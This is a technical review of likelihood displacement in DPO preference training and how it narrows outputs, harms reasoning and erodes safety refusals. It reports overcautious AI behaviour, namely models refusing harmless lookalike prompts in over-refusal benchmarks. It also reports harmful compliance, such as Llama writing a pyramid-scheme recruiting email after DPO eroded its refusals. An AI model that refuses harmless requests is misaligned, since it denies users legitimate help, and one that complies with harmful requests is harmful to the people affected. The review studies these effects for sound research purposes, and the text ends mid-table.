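$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle S_+, S_-\rangle - \|S_+\|^2$$

The first term is large when the hidden embeddings of the two responses point in similar directions. The second term subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability. The formula simplifies Razin and colleagues' theorem about longer answers. It has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

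The score depends heavily on length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector, with a squared norm of 1, the score would reduce to $|y^+|\,(|y^-| - |y^+|)$. A 20-token preferred response paired with a 30-token dispreferred one would then score 200, and swapping the two lengths would give −300. Real embeddings are not identical, but they tend to point in broadly the same direction. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between the embeddings of different responses were positive. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that the dispreferred response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs.

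The length-normalised score replaces each sum with an average:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \left\langle \frac{S_+}{|y^+|}, \frac{S_-}{|y^-|}\right\rangle - \left\|\frac{S_+}{|y^+|}\right\|^2$$

In the example with identical embeddings, the normalised score is zero for both pairs. Length still matters, because a longer dispreferred response contains more tokens for DPO to push down. But a developer who discarded the pairs with the highest raw scores would keep mostly pairs with longer preferred responses, and might teach the model to be wordy. Razin and colleagues therefore used the normalised score whenever they filtered data.

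### How well the CHES score predicts displacement

Razin and colleagues tested the raw score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset, with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They scored every pair and took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the model on each subset and measured the average change in the log-probability of that subset's preferred responses.

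On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score exactly matched ranking them by severity of displacement for every model. Preferred responses lost the most log-probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained some in the lowest-scoring one. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO.

They repeated the procedure using edit distance adjusted for length, which Pal and colleagues had linked to falling likelihoods, and then using the inner product between the last hidden embeddings of the two responses. Neither similarity measure predicted displacement. The preferred responses became more likely in almost all the subsets chosen this way, and the few falls were small. Edit distance can't detect when two responses with little shared wording have similar hidden embeddings, and the last embedding covers only one position in each response.

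This is fairly strong evidence that the score identifies troublesome pairs, because the researchers trained on each subset separately and saw the predicted difference. However, the test ranked groups of 512 pairs, so it doesn't show how reliable the score is for a single pair, and it gives no cut-off above which a pair is unsafe. The researchers also measured responses from the training subset, not held-out ones.

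The comparison also doesn't show how much a developer could predict from length alone, because neither of the alternative measures was the difference in length between the two responses. The normalised score does reflect more than length, though. When Razin and colleagues applied it to pairs of answers to unsafe requests, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, as one would expect from a measure of similarity.

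The score also depends on the model, so a developer who switches to another base model or runs a long SFT phase should recompute it. It concerns only the preferred response, so squeezing could still suppress other acceptable answers even when the score is low.

### Gradient similarity

If the probability of preferred responses is falling, the cosine similarity $\rho$ between $g_+$ and $g_-$, the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses' log-probabilities, can help explain why. When $\rho$ is positive, lowering the probability of the dispreferred response also lowers that of the preferred one.

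The cosine alone doesn't show whether that pull is strong enough to outweigh the push in the other direction. Under the gradient entanglement equations, a DPO step lowers the preferred response when

$$\rho > \frac{\|g_+\|}{\|g_-\|}$$

If the dispreferred response's gradient is twice as large, any similarity above 0.5 is enough. A cosine of 0.6 can therefore be a warning in one pair and harmless in another, and a developer who records only the cosine can't tell which. Recording the gradient norms as well requires no extra computation, because they are already needed to calculate the cosine.

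Yuan and colleagues also measured similarity token by token. The gradient of a whole response is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so the inner product for the pair is the sum over every combination of a token from one response with a token from the other:

$$\langle g_+, g_-\rangle = \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \langle g^+_k, g^-_{k'}\rangle$$

A grid of these values shows which words create the overlap. In the sentiment experiment, it showed that the overlap came from the shared wording, which a single number for each sequence could not have shown.

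Measuring at this level of detail takes a lot of compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient is a list of 7 billion numbers. A pair of 200-token responses needs two gradients at the sequence level and 400 at the token level, so the method suits a few dozen pairs better than a whole dataset. Using only the last layer's gradients would take much less compute, but it would leave out the changes to hidden embeddings that can lower the preferred response's probability.

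Gradient similarity is also more useful for explaining trends than for predicting individual runs. When Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-2, the log-probability of preferred responses fell even though the condition for a fall was not met.

### The probability-mass protocol

CHES scores and gradient similarity compare only the two responses in a pair, so a developer who wants to measure the effect on other text has to score that text directly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* turns Ren and Sutherland's set of tracked texts into an evaluation protocol. For each prompt, the SFT model and the trained model both score a fixed collection of texts. The protocol reports the average change in log-probability for each of three groups: the preferred response and its variants, the dispreferred response and its variants, and unrelated texts.

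It also tracks the likeliest output, using Ren and Sutherland's total for the top-ranked tokens, which rises as predictions become more peaked.

For standard DPO on Pythia-410M, trained for five passes over about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, the main results were as follows:

| Quantity | Change during DPO |
|---|---|
| Margin | +14.45 |
| Preferred responses | −11.90 |
| Dispreferred responses | −26.35 |
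| Unrelated texts | −27.55 |

The margin grew only because the likelihood of the dispreferred responses fell further than that of the preferred ones. The likelihood of the unrelated texts fell further still, which fits the squeezing effect. However, those texts include scrambled words as well as sensible English, and making scrambled words less likely harms nobody. The variants of the preferred and dispreferred responses are more informative about over-rejection, because many of them are answers a user might be glad to get.

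The paper also gives a change of −24.76 for the rest of the distribution but doesn't define this quantity. It differs from the −27.55, which is an average over a chosen set of texts. The −24.76 may correspond to a measure that Ren and Sutherland plotted, the log of the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one. That measure would count every alternative token, including the beginnings of good answers that no fixed collection contains. However, Ren and Sutherland had to extrapolate some of their values because the probabilities became too small to compute. Without a definition, the −24.76 is best left out of comparisons with other work.

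Other figures in the paper vary for the same model and dataset. In one passage, preferred responses fell by 10.72 and dispreferred ones by 25.73, while the most likely output rose by 6.11. An appendix gives the fall in preferred responses as only 4.84 with the same training budget, and doesn't explain the difference. The direction of change is the same in all these results, but the sizes differ enough that a developer should compare runs only if the same code scored them on the same texts.

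Results also differ between models. On Anthropic-HH, preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. That model's dispreferred responses fell by only 0.88 under DPO, so it had barely moved in either direction, and a longer run might give different results. Comparing models at a similar margin would be fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps.

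### Choosing the texts to track

The protocol can detect a loss of probability only in the texts it includes. Rewordings are the obvious way to represent acceptable answers outside the pair, but researchers have to read them before relying on them. Ren and Sutherland's two ChatGPT variants were meant to separate meaning from form, yet in one published example both keep the original reply's meaning, which is an offer of more help if the user describes their situation.

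They also found that the fine-tuned model treated everything ChatGPT wrote as very similar, whatever it meant. They suggest that ChatGPT's recurring phrases act as a fingerprint. A group of rewordings by one outside model could therefore rise or fall together because of that model's style, and a developer might mistake this for a change in how the model being trained treats their meaning.

Answers that the model wrote before preference training are closer to what users would have received than off-policy preferred responses are. Ren and Sutherland included one such answer for each prompt. If several of these answers are good and all lose probability, that is more direct evidence of over-rejection than a fall in the probability of an off-policy preferred response that the model would hardly ever have written.

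### Checking against sampled outputs

The log-probability of a fixed text does not show what the model writes after training. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement did harm by looking at refusals of unsafe requests, where a judge model could sort sampled answers into refusals and non-refusals.

A rise in log-probability, like a fall, needs to be checked against the quality of the model's outputs. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that making the better answers more likely does not consistently improve the model's win probability. A method can therefore eliminate likelihood displacement, as formally defined, without giving users better answers.

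In sampling, the SFT model and the trained model answer the same held-out prompts under the same settings, and someone compares the results. Automatic judges make this cheaper, but they assess only the criterion they are given. In a small comparison in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, GPT-5.4 had to pick the answer closer in meaning to a reference text. One prompt asked for a description of the sea from a beach. The DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times, and GPT-5.4 still chose its answer over one about building a 3D model of the sea. A count of repeated phrases would have caught the repetition. Diversity measures can also show whether samples have become more alike, and over-refusal benchmarks can show whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

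That comparison used 30 prompts, so a measured win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require nearly 400 prompts.

Sampling is a poor way to detect changes in rare answers. If an acceptable answer's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a developer would need hundreds of samples for that prompt to notice, but could see the change directly as a fall of 2.3 in the answer's log-probability. However, sampling may reveal a common new kind of bad answer that developers would miss by tracking only the log-probabilities of listed texts.

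### A procedure for one training run

1. Before training, compute the length-normalised CHES score for every pair and read some of the highest-scoring ones. If they are mostly pairs of near-equivalent answers, or pairs of refusals, expect displacement there.
2. Set aside a few hundred prompts with their pairs. For each prompt, add an answer by the SFT model, a checked rewording of each response and a reply to a different prompt. Record all their log-probabilities, and save a few sampled answers from the SFT model.
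3. During training, score these texts at regular intervals, along with the top-ranked tokens. Plot the preferred and dispreferred responses as separate curves, in total and per token.
4. If the preferred responses fall, look at the other texts. A fall in nearly everything, together with a rise in the top-ranked tokens, suggests squeezing. If the unrelated replies hold steady, similarity between the two responses is the likelier cause, and gradient similarity on a few dozen pairs can test this. Both can happen in the same run.
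5. Sample answers again at the end, and at the checkpoint where the preferred responses were least likely. Compare them with the saved answers for correctness, repetition and refusals. If they are as good or better, the displacement was probably benign, and changing the loss or the data to remove it may not be worth the trouble.

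## When over-rejection narrows outputs and causes errors

Falling log-probabilities matter to users only if the model's answers become less varied or less accurate. The squeezing effect should reduce variety, because it moves probability to outputs that were already likely. But removing wrong answers and other parts of post-training also narrow a model's outputs, so a loss of variety alone does not show over-rejection.

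### How researchers measure diversity

The usual method is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt and used four measures:

- **EAD** counts the different short word sequences in the answers and divides by the number expected if words were drawn at random. It measures variety of wording.
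- **SBERT distance** converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs of answers. It is zero if they all mean the same thing.
- **NLI diversity** uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradict each other or follow from each other.
- **The Vendi score** estimates how many distinct answers the sample contains. For 16 answers, it runs from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated).

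These measures can move in opposite directions. On creative-writing prompts, post-training raised one model's EAD from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its SBERT distance from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories had become more varied in wording but more alike in content.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues used these to find out where diversity was lost. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, from summarising to coding. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), in that order. The table shows how each stage changed the SBERT distance of the final answers, as a percentage of the base model's:

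| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

Think lost most of its diversity before preference training began. Its SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and used data from more sources, which raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from writing out its reasoning, its answers became no more varied. This suggests that the narrowing came from what the model had learned in training rather than from reasoning before answering.

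DPO then removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity, but only 11% of Think's. A simple explanation is that Think had little diversity left to lose. The two versions also had different preference data, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and extra pairs judged by GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues instead argue that the updates were small because the preferred and dispreferred responses were both close to what Think already wrote. This is doubtful, because DPO gives less weight to pairs with a large margin, not a small one, and the preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from Qwen models, according to Lambert's textbook.

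DPO sometimes made outputs slightly more diverse instead of narrowing them. This happened with Think on three maths and coding tasks, and with Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

The stage-by-stage results are correlational. They show when diversity fell, but not how much of DPO's 23-point effect on Instruct was due to over-rejection, because the two versions differ in several ways at once and the measurements cover sampled answers, not the probabilities of preferred responses.

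### How much of the loss is removal of wrong answers

A model that makes many different mistakes has diverse outputs, and nobody minds losing that kind of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues separated it out on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured SBERT distance once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones only. If post-training had only removed mistakes, the second figure would not have changed. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers varied widely:

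| Task | Share of the loss that was narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The low share for HumanEval depends partly on the measure. SBERT was built for ordinary text, and measures designed for code still found that Think's correct programs had similar structures. The shares also cover all of post-training, so they don't show how much of DPO's own effect was removing mistakes.

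Narrowing among correct answers can reduce the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, two models each solved about 49% at the first attempt. One had twice as much diversity among its correct answers, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the less diverse model was Think with its reasoning suppressed, which is not how it is normally used.

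Less diverse answers can also be better. In creative writing, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This helps a user who wants one good story, but may not help someone who wants ten different ideas.

### Narrowing without over-rejection

Preference optimisation would reduce diversity even if it worked exactly as designed. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this from the exact solution that DPO is based on. Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y$ and the others prefer $y'$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two rewards then differ by $\log[p/(1-p)]$. Putting this into the formula for the best model gives

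$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of people prefer $y$, the ratio in brackets is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises it to the tenth power, giving about a million. A model that started with the two answers equally likely would then give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% preferred $y$, the model would still give it 88% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the model would match the population in both cases.

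An answer preferred by a minority loses probability because it lost most of its own comparisons. This differs from over-rejection, in which an answer loses probability because training pushed down a different one. Both reduce diversity, and measuring sampled answers can't distinguish between them.

Slocum and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss. The KL penalty has two effects. It keeps the model close to the reference model, and it rewards varied outputs. They gave each effect its own setting, with $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference:

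$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary DPO. Two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, one fine-tuned with DPO and the other with $\alpha = 2\beta$, were asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model kept reusing the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. Sampling from it at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, added variety but also strings of nonsense. The model with $\alpha = 2\beta$ gave more varied stories with much less nonsense.

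Changing the loss did increase diversity, but this result doesn't isolate the cause that Slocum and colleagues propose. A larger $\alpha$ also makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin, so training pushes the dispreferred response down less far, and that would reduce squeezing too.

DPO also has no target for dividing probability among several good answers. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, studied this in agents that navigate grids, solve rule puzzles and shop on a simulated website. They trained the same model on the same data with DPO and with a loss that sets target odds between successful actions. They measured diversity as the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of valid attempts, so an agent that succeeds in six of ten valid attempts, using two strategies,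 scores 0.2. The second loss produced more successes and more distinct strategies on all three benchmarks. This shows that the choice of loss affects both success and diversity, but not that DPO lost strategies because it pushed down failures.

### What happens when researchers intervene

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a more direct test, using a method that weakens the push on a dispreferred response once that response is very unlikely. This reduced the drop in a small Pythia model's log-probability for unrelated texts from 27.55 to 1.42 or 3.86, depending on the criterion for "very unlikely". The log-probability of preferred responses rose by about 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9. The model and data were the same, so the strength of the push caused most of the difference.

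The gated runs also ended with a margin of about 8.5 to 8.9, compared with 14.45 for DPO, so some of the benefit may come from training less far. The experiment measured the likelihood of fixed texts, so it can't show that the model's own answers became more varied.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, studied a more extreme kind of narrowing, in which a model repeats a single token or word. They trained models to rank answers by average log-probability per token, using a loss that keeps widening the gaps between answers long after DPO would have stopped. Within six times the normal training budget, 14 of 17 base models collapsed. Llama-2-7B ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the fragment "textt".

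They traced the collapse to a shift in the model's final hidden embeddings, which training had moved by nearly the same vector at every position in both preferred and dispreferred answers. Such a shift barely changes the difference between two answers, so a loss based on that difference does little to stop it. Once the shift is large enough, it raises one token's score above all the others.

Li and colleagues showed that the shift causes the collapse. Adding the vector to an untrained base model made it collapse in the same way, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. In the collapsed Llama-2 model, subtracting half of the vector's effect on the token scores reduced the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

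Ordinary DPO produced a smaller shift of the same kind, but the model did not collapse. With $\beta = 0.1$, only 3% of the DPO model's answers were degenerate, and a reward model scored its answers higher than the base model's on 68% of prompts. After three times as much training, the figures were 1% and 66%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each loss pushes the margin $M$. A DPO update shrinks to about 1% of its initial weight once $\beta M$ reaches 5. For an average answer of 182 tokens, that is a margin of about 0.3 per token, whereas their ranking loss keeps pushing until the margin is about 42 per token.

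Likelihood displacement also predicted collapse poorly. In Gemma-2-9B, the preferred responses became slightly more likely, yet most samples cycled through forms of the word "crash". In Llama-3.2-3B, the log-probability of dispreferred responses fell by more than 30 per token, but the samples stayed nearly as fluent as before. The tokens that became dominant were usually far less likely under the base model than its most likely tokens, so squeezing doesn't explain their dominance either.

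Li and colleagues also compared 17 training runs on UltraFeedback with various losses and settings. Runs that ranked unseen answers more accurately tended to produce worse answers. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of about −0.8 with the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the run's answer higher than the base model's. This is only a correlation, and most of the losses were more aggressive than DPO.

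### Models that are too diverse

Lost probability can also spread across many unlikely tokens rather than concentrate on one. This happened when Li and colleagues trained base models with SimPO at its usual settings, and the samples turned into strings of unrelated words. The reward model scored the base model's answer higher than the trained model's on about nine prompts in ten. A diversity measure that ignored quality might count this change as an improvement.

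Whether a model is too narrow depends on how varied its answers should be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard. They divide the chance that two model answers match by the chance that two human answers match. If people split evenly between yes and no, two of their answers match half the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so the ratio is 1.64. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too diverse if it is below 1.

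They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the two Gemma models were too narrow and the two Qwen models were too diverse compared with programs that people had submitted.

SFT on enough human answers corrected both kinds of error. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1. With less data, SFT could make the error worse. One Qwen model's median ratio started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering. This training never pushed any answer down, so a small SFT dataset can narrow a model without over-rejection. Skobelev and colleagues did not test DPO.

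### Errors in reasoning

Over-rejection could also make a model less accurate. Cho and colleagues point out that if a correct answer and an incorrect one both lose probability, that probability goes to answers outside the training data, which may also be wrong.

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, looked for this in maths. They collected wrong solutions written by Qwen3-8B and had a stronger model correct each one with as few changes as possible. This gave about 4,000 pairs that differed mainly where the reasoning went wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on these pairs with several losses:

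| Training | Six maths benchmarks | Connect Four (not in the training data) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Separate terms for each answer | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| Separate terms with a moving threshold | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |
| SFT on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |

DPO hardly changed the maths score, while the losses with separate terms raised it by about 5 points. Late in DPO training, the implicit reward of the correct solutions stopped growing and that of the wrong ones dropped sharply. The losses with separate terms raise the correct solution's implicit reward and lower the wrong one's independently, so a large drop in the wrong solution's reward can't make up for a lack of growth in the correct one's.

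Each case used the same data and starting model, so the loss caused the gap in maths scores. It's less certain that the stalled probability of correct solutions explains the gap, because the losses also differ in when their updates fade. DPO did more good than its maths score shows, since it nearly tripled the Connect Four score and slightly improved instruction following, which SFT made worse.

Pairs with small differences can still be useful for training. *Unintentional Unalignment* and related work link similar responses to larger falls in probability, but *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that DPO worked better with plausible wrong solutions than with ordinary ones. A reward model scored the plausible solutions almost as highly as correct ones, and their mistakes were mostly wrong facts or theorems inside otherwise coherent reasoning. This result doesn't contradict the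 theory, because two solutions can be similar in quality without having similar hidden embeddings, but it is a reason not to avoid every pair that looks close.

### Errors in clinical question answering

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, compared SFT and DPO on questions from US medical licensing exams. The models had to write out the answer instead of choosing a letter. For DPO, the preferred response was the correct answer and the dispreferred one was a wrong option picked at random. The table shows the share of 500 test questions that each model answered with an exact match:

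| Model | No training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.630 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.640 |

DPO improved all three models, but it beat SFT only on Llama and did worse on the other two. Tanna and Jindal suggest that training against a random wrong option helps little when a model already has extensive medical knowledge, and helps more with a weaker model such as Llama. Three models are too few to establish that pattern. DPO's advantage on Llama also depends on the measure. On a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, DPO scored lower than SFT (0.113 versus 0.124).

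Tanna and Jindal attribute the poor results to "mode collapse", because the DPO loss on the two stronger models fell almost to zero near step 400 and then rose again. But a low loss only means that the margins were wide. They did not report the probabilities of the correct answers or the diversity of the samples, so we can't tell whether over-rejection was involved. Each DPO result also comes from a single training run, and DPO and SFT used different learning rates. The study is still a good reason to be careful with random wrong answers, though it is weak evidence about why they led to poor results.

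### Evidence that pushing answers down helps

Lin and Han's experiment also contains evidence in favour of negative updates. Training with only the term that raises the correct solution's implicit reward lowered the maths score from 46.8 to 45.3. It also made the wrong solutions more likely, because they shared most of their text with the correct ones. Adding the term that pushes wrong solutions down brought the score to 51.5. The two losses differed only in that term, so it caused the improvement. This suggests that DPO did poorly on these data because it tied the two answers together, not because it pushed wrong answers down.

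Razin and colleagues note that displacement isn't necessarily a problem. DPO can improve a model while it happens. Preferred summaries became less likely during DPO in *From r to Q*, yet in Luo and colleagues' experiments, a DPO model of the same size wrote summaries that beat the SFT model's 84% of the time. These were separate runs, but they make it hard to argue that displacement normally ruins the output.

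Negative updates may also help a model with unfamiliar prompts. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO and recorded the finished models' answers to prompts from a different dataset. They then measured whether each half of the loss had moved the model towards or away from those answers at different points in training. Early on, raising the probability of preferred responses moved the model towards its final answers, while lowering the probability of dispreferred ones moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. On prompts like those in training, most of the movement towards the final answers came from raising the preferred responses.

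A model that moves towards its final answers may not be improving, because those answers could be bad. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the downward push early in training and, in a separate run, the upward push late in training. Each time, they removed the half that had been moving the model away from its final answers, and the win rate fell. This is causal evidence that both halves are useful even when they seem to work against each other. Wang and colleagues also raised win rates above those of standard DPO by gradually shifting weight from the preferred to the dispreferred responses during training.

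## Comparison with over-refusal in safety training

Safety training teaches a chatbot to turn down harmful requests. Over-rejection can undo this, because pushing down one refusal may also suppress others until the model starts to comply with those requests. Over-refusal is the opposite problem, in which the model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A developer who treats one problem without measuring the other can easily make the other worse.

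### When training on refusals makes a model refuse less

Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, most of which the models already refused. They left out 15 requests because they lacked human-labelled answers, and trained on 85% of the rest, or about 370. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model sorted the answers into refusals and non-refusals. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. Each model was then trained with DPO for one pass over its own pairs, or about a dozen updates.

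The models already refused so often that over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Llama, for instance, twice declined in almost the same words to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out requests. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Picking the winner of same-kind pairs at random led to similar results, which suggests that they were not caused by the reward model favouring answers that sounded more helpful.

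This resembles the single-word runs in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The researchers also trained each model only on pairs of refusals and, in a separate run, only on pairs of non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. We would expect this for pairs of refusals, because training on them pushes down wording that most refusals share. The fall is harder to explain for pairs of non-refusals, where training makes one compliant answer more likely and another less likely. Perhaps the upward push spread to compliant answers to other requests.

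The falls also reflect aggressive training. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest that kept training stable. Luo and colleagues trained the same Gemma model on different data with plain DPO, and its refusal rate on held-out harmful requests fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

### What kept the refusals

Razin and colleagues compared plain DPO with three alternatives. The first added an SFT loss term for the preferred responses. The second replaced the model's own pairs with human-labelled answers from SORRY-Bench, written by a range of models, so that every pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, whose two responses had the least similar representations in the model.

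| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same pairs with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Ended higher than with the SFT term |

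In the filtered runs, the preferred responses still lost a lot of log-probability, yet the models refused more often than those trained with the SFT term. Most of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. Ranking the runs by the log-probability of preferred responses would put the filtered runs well below those with the SFT term, even though the filtered runs better achieved the training's goal.

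The comparison did not favour filtering, since Razin and colleagues tried three weights for the SFT term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate, but reused the learning rate from plain DPO for the filtered runs. However, 5% of the data is about 18 pairs, so the filtered models also trained far less. Less training could explain an unchanged refusal rate, but not a rise. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would have separated the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of using fewer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

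The results with human-labelled pairs complicate the usual advice to prefer on-policy data. Squeezing should be weaker when the dispreferred response comes from the model itself, but here the on-policy pairs caused the damage, while the off-policy, human-labelled pairs did not. Two samples from a model that nearly always refuses are likely to be alike, and that similarity seems to have mattered more than their source. The learning rate was also five times lower for the human-labelled pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

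Developers can build preference pairs that contrast a refusal with an answer. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers first used human-written refusals as preferred responses and the SFT model's own answers as dispreferred ones. They then adopted a second scheme, in which a system prompt made the SFT model write the refusal itself. Either scheme can still produce a pair of two refusals if the SFT model already declines the request, so it helps to leave such requests out.

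### Over-refusal and its benchmarks

A request such as "How to kill a python process" contains a violent word but is only about stopping a computer program. We can call such requests "lookalike prompts".

XSTest, one of the standard benchmarks, includes 250 hand-written lookalike prompts that experts checked. It scores each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. OR-Bench has 80,000 lookalike prompts in ten categories. A language model generated them from toxic seed words, and several other models checked them. OR-Bench also has a hard subset of prompts that even strong models tend to refuse, and a set of toxic prompts to identify models that comply with everything.

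The same model can score quite differently on different over-refusal benchmarks. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tested released chat models on held-out prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 80% of the XSTest prompts but only 26% of those from OR-Bench's hard subset. Gemma-7B-it answered 70% and 62%, so it looked more cautious than Llama on XSTest but far less cautious on OR-Bench. Both models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

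A model can score perfectly on harmful prompts by refusing everything, or on harmless prompts by refusing nothing, so researchers need to measure its refusal rate on both. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together for this reason. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, plot each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts against its rate on harmful ones. When they trained five models only on refusals, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 steps, and the other two did so within 30.

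People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Two people who labelled 300 responses for Zbib and colleagues agreed on 89% of them, but on only 75% of the responses to prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Responses that don't refuse a harmful prompt aren't always harmful, either. Of 44 that did not effectively refuse, 25 were harmful, and the others were mixed or confused, or redirected the user safely.

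### Harmless cues that become reasons to refuse

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to harmless wording in harmful training prompts. One of their example prompts asks for help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the prompt also contains "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Training a model to refuse the whole prompt can teach it to associate all of these with refusal. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

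They extracted the triggers with GPT-4o, which removed the harmful intent from each training prompt and kept the rest. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. They then reworded each trigger in three steps that moved it further from the original, and measured how often a Llama 3 model without safety training refused them before and after SFT:

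| Prompt | Before SFT | SFT on refusals only | SFT with harmless examples weighted at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
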